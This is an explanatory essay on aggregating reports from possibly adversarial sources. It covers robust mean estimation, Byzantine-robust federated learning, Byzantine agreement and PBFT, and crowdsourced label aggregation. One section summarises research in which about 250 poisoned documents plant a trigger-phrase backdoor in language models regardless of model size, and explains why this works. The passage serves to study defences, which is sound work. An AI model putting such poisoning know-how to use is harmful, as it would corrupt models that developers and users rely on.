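The filter usually removes some honest reports too. For normally distributed data, Diakonikolas and Kane choose the cutoff so that at least two thirds of the reports removed in each round are adversarial, which makes the data cleaner each time. If the collector knows only a limit on the variance of the honest reports, it can instead remove reports at random, with a higher probability for those further out. A third option is to give suspicious reports less weight without removing them. This avoids randomness but can take as many rounds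 as there are adversaries.

Some adversaries may remain when the filter stops, but the low variance limits how far they can shift the mean. If the variance is at most 1 + λ in every direction, they can add an error of at most order √(ελ). The rest of the error comes from honest reports that the adversary or the filter removed.

For normal data with known variance, the filter's error is of order ε√log(1/ε) regardless of the number of components, which is close to the best possible order, ε. Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that no fast algorithm in a broad class can achieve order ε against an adversary who both inserts and removes reports. If the collector knows only that the standard deviation of the honest reports is at most σ in every direction, the error is of order σ√ε, the same as for single numbers.

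The comparison in step 2 needs a benchmark for the honest variance. Donoho and Gasko found that various rules that reject apparent outliers and average the rest break down at an adversarial share of 1/(d + 1) or less. The filter also rejects and averages, but it uses a benchmark that the collector knew beforehand, so adversaries cannot distort it.

It also needs many reports. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, proved that about d/ε² reports are enough for normal data and about (d/ε) log d for data with bounded variance. For d = 100 components and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 and 4,600 reports, ignoring constants and, in the first case, logarithmic factors. They also found that a direct implementation of the original filter removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its cutoffs were too cautious, so they tuned the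 cutoffs to the data.

With too few reports, the filter can fail in the opposite way, by discarding honest reports. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* tested it on 500 reports with 500 components each, of which 10% were corrupt. The plain mean had an error of 2.47 and the original filter an error of 13.49. When there are as many components as reports, chance alone makes honest data vary about four times as much as expected in some direction. The original filter's threshold was about 1.7, so it treated this variation as a sign of attack and kept removing honest reports.

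Raising the threshold to allow for this effect reduced the error to 1.07, about what the honest reports alone would give. The corrected filter took a fifth of a second. With 200 reports, its error was 1.69, compared with 17.06 for the original filter. In tests with corrupt reports hidden at the typical distance of honest ones, the component-by-component and geometric medians did considerably worse than the corrected filter, even with plenty of data.

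The correction makes colluders harder to detect in small groups. With 20 reports of 100 components, the raised threshold would be about 30. Two colluders at a distance of 10 add only about 9 to the variance in their direction, so the filter would normally not remove them.

### Learning from many contributors

The filter is least suited to problems with few sources and an enormous number of components, which are common in machine learning. In federated learning, for example, hospitals or phones train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, every contributor computes a gradient, a list of the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would most reduce the model's errors on that contributor's data. A server combines the gradients, updates the model and sends it back. If the server takes the plain average, a single contributor who knows the other gradients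 can make the average any value it wants.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed an influential early defence, Krum, in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. Krum scores each report by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and outputs the report with the lowest score. An honest report should have many others close by.

In the nine-source example, with up to two adversaries, Krum scores each report using its five nearest neighbours. If both adversaries report 1,000, the reports of 99, 100 and 101 tie for the lowest score, at 19, and any of them is a good answer. But if both adversaries report 103, 102 has the lowest score, at 8. The smaller lie causes a larger error because it adds close neighbours to the high end of the honest range. Krum's answer is off by 2, while the median is off by 1 and the plain mean by 0.67.

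Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) turned this weakness into a general attack in *A Little Is Enough*. The adversaries estimate the mean and standard deviation of each component from their own honest data. They all report the mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation, chosen so that some honest reports lie further from the mean than theirs. With 20% of the contributors corrupt, the attack lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. It worked against Krum, the component-by-component trimmed mean and a more elaborate rule built on Krum.

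The number of components explains why such a small shift is enough. In a model with a million parameters, shifting each component of the gradient by 0.1 standard deviations puts the report at a Euclidean distance of 100 standard deviations from the honest mean. A typical honest gradient is 1,000 away, so the shifted report is closer to the centre than the honest ones. Krum's guarantee requires the true gradient to be larger than a multiple of the honest noise, which grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. Gradients shrink as training converges, so this condition eventually fails.

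Repeated rounds help the adversaries, who can push the same way every time, but can also help the defence. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) had each contributor send a running average of its gradients. Averaging over rounds partly cancels honest noise but not a persistent push, so the adversaries have less noise to hide in. The server also limits how far any one report can move the result from the previous round's.

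The server now typically limits the length of large gradients before applying a robust rule. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed limit helps against some attacks but makes others worse. It also proved that recalculating the limit from each round's gradients preserves the robust rule's guarantees. These guarantees, like the older ones, assume a bound on the number of adversaries and on how much honest contributors differ.

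### Honest contributors who differ

That second bound matters because honest contributors' data can differ for good reasons. A children's hospital and a geriatric clinic will send different gradients even if both follow the protocol, and a robust rule can't easily distinguish an unusual patient population from an attack.

Suppose nine hospitals each report an average, and the collector wants the mean of the honest reports. Seven report 100 and two report 130. The right answer is 106.7 if all nine are honest and 100 if the two that reported 130 are lying. The collector sees the same nine numbers in both cases, so any rule is wrong by at least 3.3 in one of them.

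Neither collecting more data from each hospital nor using momentum helps, because the differences between hospitals are real and will not average out. In general, if honest contributors differ from one another with a standard deviation of ζ, the unavoidable error is of order ζ√ε. This is the bounded-variance result with real differences in place of noise. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2022) proves a corresponding lower bound for training.

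The error also falls unevenly across hospitals. If the two unusual hospitals are honest, a rule that discards their reports produces a model that suits the other seven but may work poorly for patients at those two. The server can reduce the problem by grouping similar contributors or by checking some of the data itself, but both methods need information beyond the reports.

### When a fixed number of documents is enough

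All the guarantees so far depend on the share of sources that are adversarial, so adding honest sources reduces the error if the number of adversaries stays fixed. One might therefore expect a language model trained on more text to be harder to corrupt.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The training text included poisoned documents, each containing a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. These were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour in which the model produces gibberish after the trigger phrase but behaves normally otherwise.

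About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The share of all documents is the wrong measure because a language model learns what text tends to follow what, and the trigger phrase occurs only in the poisoned documents. Among the documents that bear on how to continue after that phrase, the adversarial share is 100%, and adding clean text doesn't lower it. If the model's output were instead a mean over its training data, such a tiny share of documents with bounded influence would barely change it.

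The main experiments used a fairly harmless backdoor and models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they don't show how many documents a more complex behaviour or a much larger model would require. Whatever that number is, a share-based guarantee can rule out this kind of attack only if its bound on ε holds within every subset of the data that can shape a distinct behaviour. This is difficult to ensure because an adversary can create a new subset by inventing a phrase that no honest author has used.

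## Reaching agreement without a trusted collector

Without a collector, each of the nine sources has to gather the others' reports and apply the rule itself. Suppose the two liars send 1,000 to some honest sources and 0 to others. Sources that received 1,000 compute a median of 101 and sources that received 0 compute 99, so the honest sources disagree even though both estimates are good.

The disagreement can be disastrous when the decision is yes or no. Suppose seven loyal generals favour attacking by 4 to 3, and two traitors tell some of them "attack" and the others "retreat". The generals who hear "attack" count 6 to 3 for attacking, while the rest count 5 to 4 for retreating, so only part of the army attacks.

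Lamport and colleagues deal with this by making sure that all loyal generals hold the same list of reports. If they do, and they all apply the same rule to it, they must reach the same decision, and everything known about medians and majority votes applies again. The problem then reduces to how one general can send a single value to the rest. They call the sender the commander and the receivers lieutenants, and set two requirements, the interactive consistency conditions:

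- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

If the commander is a traitor, IC2 does not apply, and the loyal lieutenants only have to obey the same order. The generals build the shared list by taking turns as commander, each sending their own report as the "order".

### Why three generals cannot handle one traitor

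Engineers used to assume that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, since two good processors outvote a bad one. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that this is wrong if the faulty processor can send inconsistent information to the other two. The proof compares two situations:

- **The lieutenant is the traitor.** The commander orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat.
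- **The commander is the traitor.** The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both situations, so must act the same way in both. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack if Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, so Lieutenant 1 must also attack when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey an order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which violates IC1. Further discussion between the lieutenants does not help if the traitor sticks to the same story.

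Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often go wrong in this field and refer readers to the 1980 paper for a rigorous version.

The result extends to larger groups by simulation. Suppose six generals had a procedure for coping with two traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing two parts. One traitor would then control only two parts, which the procedure can handle, so the two loyal generals would satisfy both conditions. But three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so the six-general procedure cannot exist. The same argument rules out any group of 3f generals with f traitors, so n must be at least 3f + 1. Nine members can therefore handle two traitors but not three, whereas a median computed by a trusted collector withstands four.

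### An algorithm for four generals

With four generals and one traitor, one round of relaying is enough:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the order was.
3. Each lieutenant now has three versions of the order and follows the majority. If there is no majority, the lieutenant retreats by default. A missing message also counts as "retreat".

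Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor and tells the other lieutenants "retreat". Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2 and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3, and so attacks. Lieutenant 2 does the same.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and tells Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack and Lieutenant 3 to retreat. All three lieutenants are loyal and relay what they heard to each other, so each has two "attacks" and one "retreat", and they all attack. The method also works for numbers if the lieutenants take the median instead of the majority. If the commander sends 97, 100 and 1,000 to the three lieutenants, they all choose 100.

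One round of relaying is not enough against two traitors, because a traitorous lieutenant can relay different orders to different lieutenants. For example, suppose there are seven generals, including a traitorous commander and one traitorous lieutenant. The commander tells three loyal lieutenants to attack and two to retreat. The traitorous lieutenant then relays "attack" to some of the loyal lieutenants, who count 4 to 2 and attack. He relays "retreat" to the others, who count 3 to 3 and retreat by default.

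The solution is for each lieutenant to relay the commander's order by acting as commander in a smaller run of the algorithm, which prevents a traitor from relaying it inconsistently. Each additional traitor requires another layer of these runs.

This takes many messages. With nine members and two traitors, the last round alone involves 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 messages for each commander, or 3,024 once every member has taken a turn as commander. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong gave methods that need far fewer messages as the group grows. They also proved that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, so tolerating two traitors requires at least three.

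### What the messages have to guarantee

Lamport and colleagues make three assumptions about messages:

1. Every message arrives as the sender wrote it.
2. The receiver knows who sent it.
3. The receiver can detect that a message is missing.

Knowing the sender is the most important of these. If the traitorous Lieutenant 3 could send "retreat" in Lieutenant 2's name and block or discredit the real message, Lieutenant 1 would count two "retreats" against one "attack" and disobey a loyal commander. A traitor who could invent extra members would be even more dangerous, because the fake members could push the share of traitors past the one-third limit.

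In practice, a receiver treats a message as missing if it does not arrive within a fixed time. This requires a known limit on how long messages take and roughly synchronized clocks. Members cannot distinguish a broken communication line from a faulty member at one end of it, so line failures also count towards f.

### What signatures change

Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor, because a lieutenant can lie about what the commander said. Signatures prevent this lie. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message undetected, and that anyone can check a signature. Traitors may still forge one another's signatures.

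Suppose a traitorous commander sends a signed "attack" to one lieutenant and a signed "retreat" to the other. When the lieutenants exchange messages, both see two conflicting orders with the commander's signature, which proves the commander is a traitor. Both then follow the same fixed rule, such as retreating when signed orders conflict, so they reach the same decision.

In larger groups, each lieutenant who receives a new order signs it and forwards it to everyone who has not yet signed it. The process lasts f + 1 rounds, and an order that arrives in the last round must carry f + 1 different signatures. With at most f traitors, at least one of those signatures belongs to a loyal general, who has already sent the order to everyone else. So a traitor cannot reveal an order to one loyal lieutenant in the last round and hide it from the others.

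If members can check each other's signatures and their messages arrive on time, they can broadcast one member's value even when f of the n members are traitors, for any f < n. Dolev and Strong published this general theorem in 1983, and the blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) states it. For example, if seven of nine generals are traitors, the two loyal ones will still act on the same order.

However, the theorem covers only a single sender's order. To hold a vote, the members also need an honest majority. Suppose four of eight members sign "yes" and the other four sign "no", and either group might be the traitors. Strong validity requires the decision to match the honest members' proposal when they all agree, so it must be yes if the first group is honest and no if the second is. The signatures show who said what but not who is honest, so no rule can satisfy both requirements. A vote therefore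 needs at least 2f + 1 members, the number Lamport gives when summarizing what signatures achieve in Pease and colleagues' paper. With reliable signatures and prompt messages, members without a collector can withstand as many liars as a trusted collector could.

A traitor can copy a signed "attack" order from yesterday and present it as today's, so Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering the messages. Gong, Lincoln and Rushby (1995), in *Byzantine Agreement with Authentication*, show that signed-message protocols may fail if their authentication provides no more than simple digital signatures do.

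A system that only has to survive random malfunctions, however, does not need signatures that can defeat an intelligent forger. Lamport complains that most designers overlooked this, ruled out signatures as too expensive, and used 3f + 1 processors where 2f + 1 would have been enough.

### When messages can take any length of time

On the internet, a message may take a millisecond or a minute, and an attacker may be able to slow it down. A member who hears nothing from a colleague can't tell whether the colleague has failed or is just slow. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that, because of this, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the members ever reach a decision if there is no limit on delays. This holds even if no member lies, every message eventually arrives, and at most one member may crash.

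The first of the proof's two steps shows that some set of starting inputs leaves the outcome open. Suppose the inputs always settled the outcome, with some sets leading to 0 and others to 1. If we change one member's input at a time to get from a set that leads to 0 to one that leads to 1, at some point a single member's input must change the outcome. But that member might crash before sending anything. The others would then have to decide without its input, so they would reach the same decision whichever input it had, which contradicts the assumption.

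The second step shows that unlucky delays can keep the outcome open forever. If delivering a certain message always settled the outcome, the result would at some point depend on the order in which one member received two messages. That member might crash, and the others would again have to decide without knowing the order. So the messages can always arrive in an order that leaves the outcome open, even though each one eventually arrives.

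Harvard's course notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* explain that the theorem proves only that no algorithm can cope with every possible single failure, not that agreement usually fails. Fischer and colleagues suggest getting around the theorem by making realistic assumptions about timing, or by requiring a decision only with probability 1, which allows members to use random choices.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) took the first approach in an algorithm now known as PBFT, which keeps copies, or replicas, of a service such as a file system on different machines. The honest replicas never carry out requests in conflicting orders, however long messages take. Clients are guaranteed an eventual reply only if delays do not keep growing indefinitely. An attacker who slows the network can therefore stall the service but cannot make it give wrong answers.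 Some earlier systems relied on timing for correctness, so an attacker could delay honest machines until the others expelled them as faulty.

PBFT uses 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones, and each important step needs the support of a quorum of 2f + 1. With f = 2, that means seven replicas and quorums of five. A quorum can't be larger, because two replicas may never respond. Any two quorums share at least three replicas, and at most two of those are faulty, so at least one is honest. In general, two quorums share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 replicas.

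The system stays consistent because any two quorums share an honest replica. One replica, the primary, assigns each request a number, and the replicas execute requests in numerical order. A faulty primary might assign the number 12 to two different requests. For a quorum to endorse each one, some honest replica would have to endorse both. Honest replicas never endorse two requests for the same number under the same primary, so at most one can get a quorum. If the primary appears to have failed, the others replace it, and the new primary collects information from a quorum. Because the quorums overlap, that information includes every request the replicas have already committed to.

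With six replicas and two possible traitors, a quorum can require at most four replicas, since two might not respond. Two quorums of four might share only two replicas, and both could be traitors that endorse a different request in each quorum.

A client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent the same reply, since at least one of them must be honest. This requires the replicas to be deterministic, meaning they give identical results when they process the same requests in the same order.

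The protection has little effect on speed. In Castro and Liskov's test, a file system built on PBFT was only 3% slower than a standard one without replicas. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) reported results from 2% faster to 24% slower. The later version also defends against a mobile adversary, who moves from machine to machine, by periodically restoring replicas whether or not anyone suspects them. The system can then survive any number of faulty replicas over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third are faulty within any short window.

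Castro and Liskov write that replication has little benefit when failures are strongly correlated, because the chance of exceeding PBFT's bound on f is then not much lower than the chance of a single failure. They recommend, among other measures, giving each replica different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators.

### Approximate agreement

Even when members' values only need to be close together, the group needs as many members as it would for exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues show that if three generals, one of them a traitor, could agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes, they could also agree on whether to attack. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant whose time falls in between asks what the other has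 decided and does the same, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants' times differ by at most ten minutes, so they cannot reach opposite decisions. But three generals cannot agree on an order when one is a traitor, so they cannot agree on an approximate time either.

Approximate agreement does have two advantages. It is possible even when message delays have no limit, as Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, recount. And when messages arrive on time, there is a very simple method. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, describe it as follows. In each round, every member:

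1. sends its current value to the others;
2. sorts the values it received and discards the f highest and the f lowest;
3. averages the remaining values with its own and adopts the result.

This is a trimmed mean that each member computes separately. In the nine-source example, suppose the liars try to keep the honest members from agreeing by sending 0 to those below 100 and 1,000 to those above it. The member with 97 receives 0, 0, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 103. It discards both zeros, 102 and 103, and averages 98, 99, 100 and 101 with its own 97 to get 99. The members with 98 and 99 also move to 99, while those with 101, 102 and 103 move to 101. If the member with 100 receives one 0 and one 1,000, it stays at 100.

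The honest values then lie between 99 and 101, so one round has cut their spread from 6 to 2. If the liars keep doing this, the spread falls to 0.8 after the second round and 0.32 after the third. It approaches zero without reaching it, so the members have to decide what spread is small enough.

The honest members' values always stay within the honest range. A member receives at most f false values, so if it keeps one, it must have discarded at least one honest value that was at least as high and another that was at least as low. The false value it kept is therefore between two honest values.

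Liars can still influence where in that range the honest members end up. If both liars send 1,000 to everyone, the honest members' values after one round lie between 100.6 and 101. They stay in that interval in later rounds, so the final value is up to 1 too high.

In a fully connected group, the method needs more than 3f members. Suppose a group of six has two honest members at 0, two honest members at 10, and two liars. The liars send −5 to the low pair and 15 to the high pair. Each low member discards both −5s and both 10s, leaving only 0s. Each high member discards both 0s and both 15s, leaving only 10s. The two pairs therefore never move closer.

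### Networks with missing links

So far, every member has been able to talk directly to every other. In a sparse network, traitors can also cut off or distort information between members who have no direct link. Signatures limit this damage, and Lamport and colleagues show that their signed-message method works with any number of traitors as long as the loyal members can reach one another through loyal intermediaries.

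Without signatures, the usual measure of a network's resilience is its connectivity, the smallest number of members whose removal would split it. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, report that if the connectivity is 2f or less, f coordinated traitors can prevent agreement on some functions of the starting values, whatever method the members use. Some methods work with connectivity of 2f + 1, but they typically require every member to know the whole network's layout, and assume that a traitor sends the same value to all its neighbours.

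The discard-and-average method only requires members to know their own neighbours, but high connectivity does not guarantee that they will reach agreement. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two groups of ten, in which every member is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. Splitting this network would require removing ten members. One group starts at 90 and the other at 110, and each member discards the highest and lowest value it receives. Everyone in the first group receives nine 90s and one 110, discards the 110, and stays at 90. The second group stays at 110 for the same reason, so the groups never agree, even though there are no traitors.

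The method needs a stronger property called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. That member hears too many outside opinions to discard them all. Zhang and colleagues state that the method works if the network is (2f + 1)-robust and no honest member has more than f traitors among its neighbours. The network formed by the two groups of ten is only 1-robust, but the condition calls for 3-robustness even with one possible traitor. A network of nine fully connected members is 5-robust, which is just enough for f = 2. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that some 2f-robust networks fail to reach agreement, so the condition cannot be relaxed to 2f-robustness.

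A weaker condition is enough if traitors have to send the same value to all their neighbours, as over a shared radio channel. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for reaching agreement with up to f such traitors, called (f + 1, f + 1)-robustness. This requires that, for any two non-overlapping groups, either every member of one group has at least f + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least f + 1 members across both groups each have at least f + 1 neighbours outside their own group.

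Zhang and colleagues prove that checking whether a network is robust is coNP-complete, so computer scientists do not expect to find a fast method that works for every network. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) notes that this makes robustness difficult to use in teams of robots, whose links change as they move.

Zhang and colleagues find that large random networks, in which each possible link exists with the same probability, become r-robust at essentially the same density of links at which they become r-connected. Connectivity without matching robustness is mainly a risk in networks of close-knit groups with few ties between them.

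### The cost of agreeing on vectors

If the reports are lists of numbers, agreeing on each component separately can produce an invalid result. Vaidya and Garg give an example in which three honest members and one traitor try to agree on the probabilities of three possible outcomes. Each honest member assigns 2/3 to a different outcome and 1/6 to each of the other two. The group might agree on 1/6 for every outcome, which is within the honest range for each component, but these probabilities add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

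To rule this out, Vaidya and Garg require the decision to be a weighted average of the honest members' vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If the vectors have d components, f members are traitors and messages arrive on time, the group needs at least (d + 1)f + 1 members and at least the usual 3f + 1. If there is no limit on delays, even approximate agreement takes (d + 2)f + 1. With 100 components and two traitors, the minimums are 203 and 205 members.

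An example with two components shows why the number of members has to grow. Suppose three members report the three corners of a triangle, and any one of them might be lying. The decision has to lie on the line between the two honest reports. Since any pair could be the honest one, a safe decision would have to lie on all three sides of the triangle, and no such point exists.

So many members are needed because the decision must be an average of honest vectors. If the members only need to hold identical lists of vectors, 3f + 1 members are enough for any number of components, because each member can broadcast its vector one number at a time. They can then all apply a rule such as the spectral filter to the same list. The result is no longer guaranteed to be an average of honest vectors, so the members rely instead on the filter's assumptions about how honest reports are distributed.

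### Agreeing on something false

A traitorous commander can also mislead everyone by sending the same disastrous order to every lieutenant. All the relayed copies then match, so every loyal lieutenant obeys. This outcome still meets the algorithm's guarantees, because IC1 holds and IC2 does not apply.

PBFT can also reach agreement on false data. Castro and Liskov point out that a faulty client can write garbage to a shared file. The honest replicas will agree on the garbage, store it in the right order and return it accurately. The system can refuse writes from clients who lack permission, but it does not check whether the contents are true. If every replica has the same software bug, a client can receive f + 1 matching replies that are all wrong, even if no replica is malicious.

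More rounds of approximate agreement only bring the members' estimates closer to one another. To detect an error they all share, the members need evidence of the sources' accuracy or a separate check on the quantity itself.

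## Judging workers from their labels alone

A collector with no answer key can still learn which sources are accurate if the same sources answer many questions. Suppose three workers give yes/no labels to thousands of pictures and make mistakes independently. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first agrees with each of the others on 58% of the pictures (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and the other two agree with each other on 52%.

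The collector sees only these agreement rates but can calculate the workers' accuracies from them. Let s = 2p − 1 for a worker who is right with probability p, so s is 1 for a perfect worker and 0 for one who flips a coin. If two workers err independently, twice their agreement rate, minus 1, equals the product of their values of s. Here the three products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If all three workers do better than chance, the only values that fit are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which correspond to accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%.

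### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard model for this problem comes from medicine, where several clinicians may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, describe each observer by a confusion matrix. This is a table with a column for each possible true label and a row for each possible answer. Each entry is the probability of that answer given that truth, so every column adds up to 1. One doctor's table might be:

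| | Patient is healthy | Patient is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor answers "healthy" | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Doctor answers "ill" | 0.05 | 0.60 |

This doctor misses many illnesses but rarely raises a false alarm. An answer of "ill" is strong evidence because it is 12 times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one. An answer of "healthy" is only about 2.4 times as likely for a healthy patient as for an ill one.

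The collector knows neither the tables nor the true labels, but either would be easy to estimate from the other. The method therefore starts with a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current labels as true, and fill in each worker's table by counting how often the worker gave each answer to each kind of item.
2. Treat the tables as correct, and recalculate the probability of each label for each item.

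The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure". It can still settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess.

The tables take a lot of data to estimate. With ten possible labels, each worker's table has 90 free entries. Many researchers therefore use a simpler "one-coin" version, in which each worker has a single accuracy for all questions.

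*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* compared Dawid–Skene with majority voting on 800 real questions about whether one sentence implies another. With five answers per question, Dawid–Skene was right 89.9% of the time and majority voting 84.5%. With two answers per question, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse, at 75.7% against 76.9%.

### How much each vote should count

Once the collector has estimated the workers' accuracies, the best way to combine independent yes/no answers is a weighted vote. A worker who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of being right. Three workers who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41.

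The first worker therefore outvotes the other two together. If the first says yes, the others say no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of yes is 80%. A majority vote among the three is right 79% of the time, while the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. Six 60% workers would all have to disagree with the first to outvote it.

A spammer who chooses labels by coin flip gets a weight of zero, and a worker who is wrong 90% of the time gets a weight of −2.20, so the weighted vote reverses that worker's labels.

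Logarithmic weights have an advantage over simpler reputation points. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested a points system from a working product-labelling operation. Each worker started with a weight of 1, gained 0.1 for agreeing with the consensus and lost 0.1 for disagreeing, up to a maximum of 2. In simulations with five experts, five mediocre workers and two adversaries, the points system barely improved on majority voting, while Dawid–Skene beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points.

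The points failed because any worker who agrees with the consensus more than half the time eventually reaches the maximum. Experts and mediocre workers both ended with a median weight of 2. With three votes per item, even the adversaries reached 1.9, partly because each one's own vote made up a third of the consensus. These adversaries were fairly mild, since they were right between 35% and 50% of the time and voted independently.

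The condition α + β − 1 = 0 identifies spammers only when there are two labels. With more labels, a spammer is a worker whose confusion matrix has identical columns, such as someone who answers "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%, whatever the picture shows.

Raykar and Yu extend their score in the same way. The extended score adds up the squared differences between a worker's columns and runs from 0 for a spammer to 1 for a perfect worker. A worker who always recognises cats but guesses between dogs and foxes scores 0.5. Their algorithm removes the likely spammers, re-estimates the labels from the remaining workers, and repeats.

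### How many answers the collector needs

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, calculated how many answers a collector must buy for each yes/no question. They measure the quality of a crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)² over its workers, where p is the probability that a worker answers correctly. If 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess at random, q is 0.3.

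Their algorithm assigns questions to workers at random, then alternates between estimating answers and estimating reliability, much as Dawid–Skene does. It can bring the error rate down to δ with (32/q) ln(2/δ) answers per question if there are very many questions and each worker answers at least 1 + 1/q of them. No method that assigns all the questions in advance can guarantee that error rate with fewer than (1/2q) ln(1/2δ) answers per question. If q = 0.3 and each question gets ten answers, for example, all ten come from coin-flippers 2.8% of the time, and the collector can then only guess.

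For q = 0.3 and an error rate of 1%, the two formulas give 565 and 6.5 answers. That range is too wide for deciding how many answers to collect, but the formulas show how the required number grows as a crowd gets worse. Halving q doubles the number of answers the algorithm needs. In the worst case, it quadruples the number needed for majority voting, which is proportional to 1/q².

The algorithm can be useful with far fewer answers than the guarantee requires. In a test with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, q was about 0.175, and the algorithm began to beat majority voting at around eight answers per question. With much less data, the reliability estimates are mostly noise, and repeating the steps makes the answers worse.

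Karger and colleagues prove that sending extra workers to the questions that remain uncertain reduces the worst-case cost by at most a constant factor if the workers are strangers who leave after one batch. To do better, the collector needs to recognise good workers and hire them again.

### When workers copy one another

Dawid–Skene and the Karger guarantee both assume that workers' errors are independent given the true label. Under this assumption, workers agree more often than chance only if their answers depend on the truth. If some workers copy one another, high agreement is no longer evidence that they are accurate.

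Suppose five honest workers are each right 70% of the time, and four others all submit copies of one random answer sheet. Two honest workers agree on 58% of the questions, an honest worker and a copier agree on 50%, and two copiers always agree. On average, a copier agrees with the other eight workers 69% of the time, while an honest worker does so only 54% of the time.

A majority vote of all nine workers is right 58% of the time, compared with 84% for the five honest workers alone. Dawid–Skene does worse. The majority vote differs from the copied sheet only when all five honest workers contradict it, which happens on 8.5% of the questions. In the first round, the method therefore estimates that each copier is right 91% of the time and each honest worker 59%, and gives them weights of 2.37 and 0.34 respectively.

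The five honest workers now have a combined weight of 1.72, less than that of a single copier. In the next round, the copied sheet wins on every question, so the copiers appear to be right 100% of the time and the honest workers 50%. The estimates then stop changing, and the final labels are right half the time, no better than chance.

A better starting guess would not solve the problem, because treating the copied sheet as the truth fits the data better. It explains why the copiers always agree, which would be a long series of coincidences under the correct explanation. With enough questions, the wrong explanation fits better even when there are only two copiers alongside the five honest workers, although the method might not find it when it starts from the majority vote.

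The spammer test also fails. A random sheet would have identical columns if the collector could compare it with the true labels, but the collector has only the estimated labels, which the copiers match perfectly.

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, found the same pattern in simulations with 60 workers and three possible labels. The colluding workers gave the same wrong answer to half the items and the right answer to the rest. As the number of colluders grew, Dawid–Skene's accuracy quickly dropped to about 50%, while majority voting declined more gradually.

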